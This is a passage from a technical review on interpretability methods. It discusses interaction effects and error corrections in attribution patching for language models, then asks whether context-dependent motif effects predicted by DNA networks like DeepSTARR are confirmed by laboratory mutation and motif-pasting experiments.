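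The curvature comes from the model, but the two distances depend on the counterfactual. In the earlier example where the output was the square of the stream, halving both distances would reduce the interaction from 4 to 1 without changing the model. A small interaction between two similar prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model simply adds up its components' effects.

An experiment with six IOI heads fits this account. As the patched activation moved from its clean to its counterfactual value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. It was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for head 8.6, which steers attention. The sign therefore seems more characteristic of a head than the size is, because the size partly depends on how far the researcher moved the activation.

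The bound also explains why most models compiled from written programs show no interaction. The compiler stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can interact only if a later operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise their effects add, however far apart the prompts are. Even among the 30 programs with some interaction, INT was zero in nearly half the cases where patching changed the output.

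### When the gradient creates the difference

Attribution patching can create context dependence of its own, because a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and its weight on the first depends on the difference between their query–key products. The difference is 6 in one context and 0 in another, and a counterfactual key changes it to −2 in both.

| | Weight before | Weight after | True change | Change predicted by gradient |
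|---|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 0.998 | 0.119 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| Second context | 0.500 | 0.119 | −0.38 | −0.50 |

The gradient makes the key appear to matter only in the second context, although the key matters more in the first. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, as PEAP later did.

They found a second problem when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. For example, suppose the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

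Their solution, GradDrop, recalculates the estimate once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then combines the absolute values:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell\big|$$

where Î_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ blocked. The sum is divided by L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer removes its direct effect. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten gives 0.01. The final estimate is 1.1/11, or 0.1, which happens to match the true total exactly. In general, GradDrop only makes it less likely that a search will miss such a component.

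Kramár and colleagues highlighted three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated, an error that GradDrop corrected. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

This kind of cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many pairs. It helps most with single-prompt scores that researchers cluster or compare between contexts. But GradDrop discards the sign of each estimate, so it can't show whether an effect reverses.

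### Correcting the remaining error

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the remaining error to curvature in the later layers, not at the component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local value, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based only on local curvature therefore cannot fix most of the error.

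Their correction adds the second-order term to the gradient estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where g is the gradient, δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Calculating the extra term takes one more backward pass. In the squared-stream example, removing the component lowers the stream from 3 to 2 and the output from 9 to 4, a change of −5. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the first-order estimate is −6. The correction adds ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 and gives the exact answer.

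Zhang and Wang divide larger changes into several steps and apply the correction at each step. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
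| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error because the change in activation is too large. Errors on factual recall remain large after five steps, so researchers still need exact patching for that task.

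The correction can affect which components are judged to belong to a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranks 7th by exact patching on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moves it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. Head 4.11 scores 1.32, far above their suggested warning threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

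*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which uses the fact that many components' errors often have the same sign on a single prompt. The method measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the rest of its exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, it had 17–26% less error than using the same amount of time only to measure the components with the largest estimates.

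A component's error also tends to recur across prompts, so adding prompts won't necessarily remove it. On factual completion, Guided-AP calculated each component's typical error from a few prompts and used it to correct the averages over new ones, which reduced the error in those averages by 75–79% in two Qwen models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because it had measured components mainly on prompts where their estimates were large.

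### Checks that separate the two

If the scores come from gradients, researchers should first repeat the comparison with exact patching on a sample of prompts from every context. The reliability score can help them choose which components to check, but they should also check some components it doesn't flag, since it misses some errors.

Researchers can then change the value that replaces the ablated activations and see whether the difference between contexts remains. Li and Subramani, for example, used zero ablation to test whether circuits were specific to a task, then repeated the main experiments with mean ablation. The effects will usually change with the replacement, so the useful comparison is between contexts under the same replacement. A replacement that leaves the model close to chance in every context can't show whether the effect of ablation depends on context.

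A more direct test is to make the same change to the activation in both contexts. This holds a − r fixed in the equation at the start of this section, so any remaining difference comes from how the later layers respond. Mohapatra and Bassett came close to this test by making small shifts to a head's output under different instructions. Small shifts are also less likely to produce activations that never occur when the model runs normally.

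This test can miss a real difference in the component's own output, so researchers should also compare its original activations across contexts. If these are similar and the later layers respond alike, but the ablation effects still differ, the replacement is the likely cause. An effect that appears with only one counterfactual may still be real, as the induction heads show, but any claim about it should specify the counterfactual.

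## Do the conditional effects found in DNA models hold in the laboratory?

Researchers who explain a language model want to understand the model itself, and an exact ablation shows how a component affects its output. A network trained on regulatory DNA is different because it predicts a laboratory measurement. Researchers can synthesise a short DNA sequence, put it into cells and measure its activity. If the network responds to a motif in one place but not in another, they can mutate both copies in real DNA and compare the results.

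This separates two claims. Let x be a sequence that contains an occurrence m of a motif, and let x⁻ᵐ be the same sequence with m mutated. If f is the network's prediction and y is the activity measured in cells, then the occurrence has two effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = f(x) - f(x^{-m}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{cell}} = y(x) - y(x^{-m})$$

The network has a conditional effect if Δ_model differs systematically between contexts, and the cell has one if Δ_cell does. Either effect can exist without the other. The plant networks, for example, may respond more strongly to central motifs only because of how researchers aligned the training sequences. Cells may also respond to an arrangement of motifs that was too rare in the training data for a network to learn. Exact patching and better replacements can confirm only the network's effect.

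### What DeepSTARR predicts

De Almeida, Reiter and colleagues tested both claims on a large scale in *DeepSTARR predicts enhancer activity from DNA sequence* (2021). The paper appeared in a journal in 2022, and de Almeida reprinted it with its supplement in *Decoding the cis-regulatory information of enhancer sequences* (2023).

The measurements come from a method called STARR-seq. Researchers insert DNA fragments near a promoter in small rings of DNA and put the rings into cells. An active fragment causes the cell to copy that fragment into RNA, so the amount of RNA relative to the DNA supplied measures the fragment's strength as an enhancer. De Almeida and colleagues did this for the whole fruit-fly genome in one cell type, with two promoters. One was typical of genes that control development, and the other of "housekeeping" genes, which most cells need.

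DeepSTARR reads 249 letters of DNA and predicts their activity with each promoter. On part of a chromosome held out from training, its predictions had correlations of 0.68 (developmental) and 0.74 (housekeeping) with the measurements. The correlations between two repeats of the experiment were 0.73 and 0.76, so on natural sequences the network predicts the measurements almost as well as a repeat of the experiment does.

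De Almeida and colleagues scored each motif occurrence by averaging the contribution scores of its letters, which they computed with a version of DeepLIFT, using 100 shuffled copies of each sequence as references. For comparisons with laboratory mutations, they instead ran DeepSTARR on the mutated sequence and took the predicted change. This change is Δ_model itself, so errors in the attribution method cannot affect the comparison.

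### Mutating one occurrence at a time

The laboratory test used 21,758 synthetic DNA sequences, including natural enhancers, versions with every occurrence of a motif mutated, and versions with only one occurrence mutated. Three repeats of the measurements agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

Mutating motifs individually showed that copies of the same motif often have very different effects. One enhancer contains three copies of the GATA motif, and the second was the most important in both DeepSTARR's predictions and the experiment, followed by the first and then the third. Across 1,013 GATA occurrences, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.53, so the network accounts for only about 28% of the variance in the measured effects. Still, this is clear evidence that some of the network's context dependence also exists in cells.

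De Almeida and colleagues also compared copies of the same motif within a single enhancer. On average across five motifs, 57% of the enhancers that needed the motif and had at least two copies of it had one copy at least twice as important as another. Noise alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest measurements, so they made the same comparison for three control motifs, which were random strings whose mutation had no effect on activity.

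The usual way to score a motif occurrence, with a position weight matrix, ignores its surroundings. The matrix gives each letter a score for how well it fits the motif at that position, and the scores are added up, so two identical copies always get the same total. For all five motifs, DeepSTARR predicted the measured effects of single occurrences better than these scores did, even though de Almeida and colleagues tried several matrices for each motif and reported the best one. Simple linear models that included the surrounding sequence also did better than the matrices, so at least part of DeepSTARR's advantage comes from context rather than from its greater flexibility.

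### Swapping the letters beside a motif

Contribution scores suggested that a motif's importance often depends on its flanks, the letters on either side of it. Important copies of GATAA tended to have a G immediately after them, while unimportant copies tended to have a T there and a G just before.

This is only a correlation, so de Almeida and colleagues changed the flanks. In 47 enhancers with one strong and one weak GATA occurrence, they replaced the two letters on each side of one occurrence with those flanking the other. Giving the strong occurrence the weak one's flanks lowered the enhancer's activity (p = 0.001), and giving the weak occurrence the strong one's flanks raised it (p = 0.026). In one enhancer, the first change reduced activity about twentyfold and the second increased it about fourfold. DeepSTARR's contribution scores changed in the same directions.

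The swap shows that flanks affect activity, but they could do so independently of the motif, without changing its effect. To test this, de Almeida and colleagues mutated the motif again after the swap. The mutation now had a larger effect at the formerly weak occurrences than at the formerly strong ones. This experiment measures the interaction contrast in cells, because it compares the effect of mutating the motif between strong and weak flanks.

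The flanks may be part of the motif rather than its context. De Almeida and colleagues consider it possible that the protein recognises a longer motif than GATAA, which would make the weak copies incomplete. Some context dependence disappears when researchers redraw the boundary of a pattern, as it can in text when they choose different spans. Dependence on the distance between two motifs is harder to remove this way.

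### Distance between motifs

To study distance, de Almeida and colleagues first used the network alone. They placed motif A at the centre of 60 random sequences and motif B at various distances from it, then calculated

$$\text{cooperativity} = \frac{f_{AB}}{f_A + f_B - f_0}$$

where f₀ is the predicted activity without either motif, and the other terms are the predictions with one or both. A value of 1 means that the effects add up. Like other interaction measures, this one depends on the output scale, so how cooperativity changes with distance is more informative than whether it exceeds 1.

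DeepSTARR predicted that two GATA motifs reinforce each other only when they are more than about 25 letters apart, whereas AP-1 and GATA work best close together. The mutation data match these predictions. De Almeida and colleagues repeated the mutation experiments in human colon cancer cells, and the table also includes those results.

| Motif mutated | Other motif | Occurrences within 25 letters | Occurrences beyond 50 letters | Mutation does more damage when the motifs are | p |
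|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATA (fly) | GATA | 14 | 129 | far apart | 0.008 |
| AP-1 (fly) | GATA | 29 | 38 | close | 0.04 |
| AP-1 (human) | ETS | 169 | 465 | close | 0.004 |
| ETS (human) | AP-1 | 141 | 363 | close | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

This is weaker evidence than the flank swap. Nobody moved the motifs, so the close and distant pairs come from different places in different enhancers and may differ in more than spacing. The fly comparisons also rely on few close pairs.

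De Almeida and colleagues also used DeepSTARR to predict the activity of a billion random sequences, then measured 249 of them, chosen to cover a wide range of predicted activity. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.62. Three of the measured sequences each contained two GATA and two AP-1 motifs, yet their activities ranged from 0.87 to 630. The most active one had the motif spacing that raised DeepSTARR's predictions. A count of motifs would miss most of this difference, but the comparison can't show that spacing caused it, because the three sequences also differ in nearly every other letter.

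### Pasting eight motifs into 763 positions

Natural copies of a motif differ in their own letters as well as in their surroundings. Reiter, de Almeida and Stark (2023), in *Enhancers display constrained sequence flexibility and context-specific modulation of motif function*, removed this difference by pasting exactly the same sequence into many places. Their procedure resembles global importance analysis, but with real enhancers as backgrounds and cells in place of a network:

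1. Find positions where a motif matters, meaning that mutating it at least halves the enhancer's activity. There were 763 of them in 496 fly enhancers.
2. Replace the original motif with a shuffled sequence. On average, this reduced activity more than sixfold.
3. Paste the best version of each of eight motifs into the same position, one at a time.
4. Measure how much each motif raises activity above that of the shuffled version.

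The effect of a single motif differed by more than 100-fold between positions. GATA raised activity more than 20-fold at 33 positions and did not raise it at 72 others. GATA's average effect across these 763 positions is correct as an average, but it describes neither group.

The averages are still informative. The identity of the pasted motif explained 23% of the variance in the effects, with SREBP, ETS and AP-1 strongest overall and Trl weakest. The best motif to paste hardly depended on which motif it replaced, since the interaction between the two explained less than 1% of the variance. About 65% was unexplained, and Reiter and colleagues attribute it mostly to the surrounding sequence. Some of it must be measurement noise, because each effect is a difference between two measurements, but repeats agreed closely, so noise is unlikely to explain most of it.

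To see which features of the context matter, Reiter and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects. The first used only which motif was removed, how important it had been, and which motif replaced it. Its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.59. The second also used the flanks, the position within the enhancer, and the identity and distance of the other motifs present. Its correlation was 0.69, so these features raised the share of variance explained from about 35% to 48%. Much of the context dependence therefore remains unexplained.

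In separate models for each motif, on average, flanks explained 16.7% of the variance in the motif's effect, other motifs explained 6.7%, and position within the enhancer explained 0.4%. This counts against sorting occurrences by position alone in these enhancers. But the models divided each enhancer into only three zones by distance from its centre, so they could not have detected a finer pattern.

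GATA depended strongly on its flanks, and it worked less well near another GATA motif and better near an ETS motif. ETS depended only mildly on its flanks, and it worked better near GATA and less well in enhancers that already had an ETS motif. DeepSTARR had also predicted, from natural enhancers, that neighbouring GATA motifs interfere with each other.

Reiter and colleagues report that DeepSTARR also predicted the pasting results with good accuracy. That supports the network, but a model could predict many of these results from motif strength alone, because SREBP is strong and Trl is weak. A stricter test of a conditional effect is whether the model predicts where one particular motif will work.

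In a second experiment, Reiter and colleagues tried to measure all 65,536 possible eight-letter sequences at each of seven positions in two enhancers, instead of relying on known motifs. At the first position, which normally contains a GATA motif, about 600 sequences worked better than the original and 374 worked about as well. But sequences that worked at one position often failed at another, and the correlation between any two positions was below 0.4.

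### Motifs that work almost anywhere

Context matters more for some motifs than for others. Reiter and colleagues repeated the pasting experiment in human cells, using 1,354 positions in 753 enhancers. The effect of AP-1 varied more than 50-fold, but the P53 motif was strong throughout and did not depend on which other motifs were present, so an average would summarize its effect well.

Enhancers also differ in this respect. Liu and Posakony (2012), in *Role of Architecture in the Function and Specificity of Two Notch-Regulated Transcriptional Enhancer Modules*, rearranged the motifs of two fly enhancers. The activity of one changed only modestly, while the other lost its normal pattern and became active in the wrong places. In mouse photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye, *Information content differentiates enhancers from silencers in mouse photoreceptors* found that the number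 and diversity of motifs were enough to distinguish strong enhancers from inactive sequences. It also found that 40% of strong enhancers stayed strong after losing all their motifs for CRX, an important protein in these cells. The paper concludes that motifs contribute independently. That fits the data, but an enhancer could also stay strong because other motifs substitute for CRX, which would be an interaction.

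Experiments that used no neural network have also found strong context dependence. *Large-scale analysis of Drosophila core promoter function using synthetic promoters* reports that expression fell more than tenfold on average when the motifs of one promoter, RpL5, were moved into the surrounding sequences of others.

### Where DNA models still fail

DeepSTARR had favourable conditions for these tests. The mutated sequences were close to natural enhancers, and both training and testing used the same assay and cell type. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, review what happens when such conditions change, and distinguish three kinds of change:

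- In a covariate shift, the sequences differ from those in training but the rules stay the same. A single mutation is a small shift, rearranged motifs are a larger one, and fully synthetic DNA is an extreme case.
- In a label shift, a different assay measures the same biology, with its own biases and noise.
- In a concept shift, the rules themselves change because the cell type, cell state or species is different.

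Covariate shift matters most for conditional effects, because researchers find them by running networks on altered sequences. Most models learn from a reference genome, which contains only a tiny and biased sample of possible arrangements. Nagai and colleagues warn that a virtual mutation experiment can therefore mislead even when the interpretability method works perfectly. High accuracy on a held-out chromosome only partly addresses this concern, since similar sequences can occur on different chromosomes. Models trained on many cell types at once also tend to learn the features those cell types share, and can miss what makes a motif matter in only one of them.

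Some rules still hold under a concept shift. De Almeida and colleagues trained DeepSTARR only on fly cells, but its predictions for single AP-1 occurrences in human enhancers had a correlation of 0.42 with the measurements. AP-1 was the only motif they could compare in both species, so this result may not extend to other motifs.

STARR-seq also tests DNA outside its normal place in the genome, so it can show that a sequence is able to act as an enhancer even where the cell keeps it inactive. Some evidence suggests that the differences between occurrences of a motif matter in the genome too. For four of the six human motifs tested, occurrences that proteins appeared to occupy in a related cell line had significantly larger effects than unoccupied ones.

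Newer experiments test networks in living animals. *Targeted design of synthetic enhancers for selected tissues in the Drosophila embryo* designed 40 enhancers, eight for each of five tissues, and tested them in fly embryos. In cross-validation, 13% to 76% of the sequences its models predicted to be active in a tissue were active there. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* (2026) extends this approach to mice, training networks first on DNA accessibility and then on a smaller set of enhancers with known tissue activity. An earlier version, *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo*, explains that this step was necessary because cultured cells do not capture the range of tissues in a mammal.

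A designed enhancer that works is good evidence that a network has learned something true about a tissue. But the experiment tests the prediction for a whole sequence, and many different rules could have led to the same design. To test a conditional effect, researchers would still have to mutate the same motif in two contexts. *Quantitative-enhancer-FACS-seq (QeFS) reveals epistatic interactions among motifs within transcriptional enhancers* makes this argument about enhancers in developing fly tissue.

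### Networks without a laboratory test

Claims about a network itself can be tested without a laboratory. Whether head 10.10 in GPT-2 small backs up the name movers on some prompts and not on others is a question about Δ_model, so researchers can answer it by running the model. The DNA experiments show that large differences between occurrences of one pattern can be systematic, which is a reason to look for an explanation before dismissing them as noise. They do not make the claim about head 10.10 more likely.

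The experiments also don't validate saliency maps in general. The correlation of 0.53 for GATA compares how cells and DeepSTARR respond to actual mutations, and doesn't involve DeepSTARR's contribution scores. When an attribution score matches a laboratory result, the match supports both the network and the attribution method, since an error in either would usually prevent it. A mismatch doesn't show which of the two failed, so researchers also need the network's exact response to the mutation.

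Researchers can also apply the flank-swap design to prompts by changing one feature, as Mohapatra and Bassett did with the instructions, and then ablating the same pattern in both versions.

However well researchers understand a network, they need experiments to test claims about the world. Goldstein and colleagues' lineup test showed that their depression model was unlikely to have found an interaction by chance, but only a new trial could confirm that married and unmarried patients respond differently to the two treatments. For many DNA networks, the experiment would be much easier. For example, inserting one motif at successive positions in a plant enhancer would show whether the sawtooth in the plant networks comes from the DNA helix or from the way the networks pool information.
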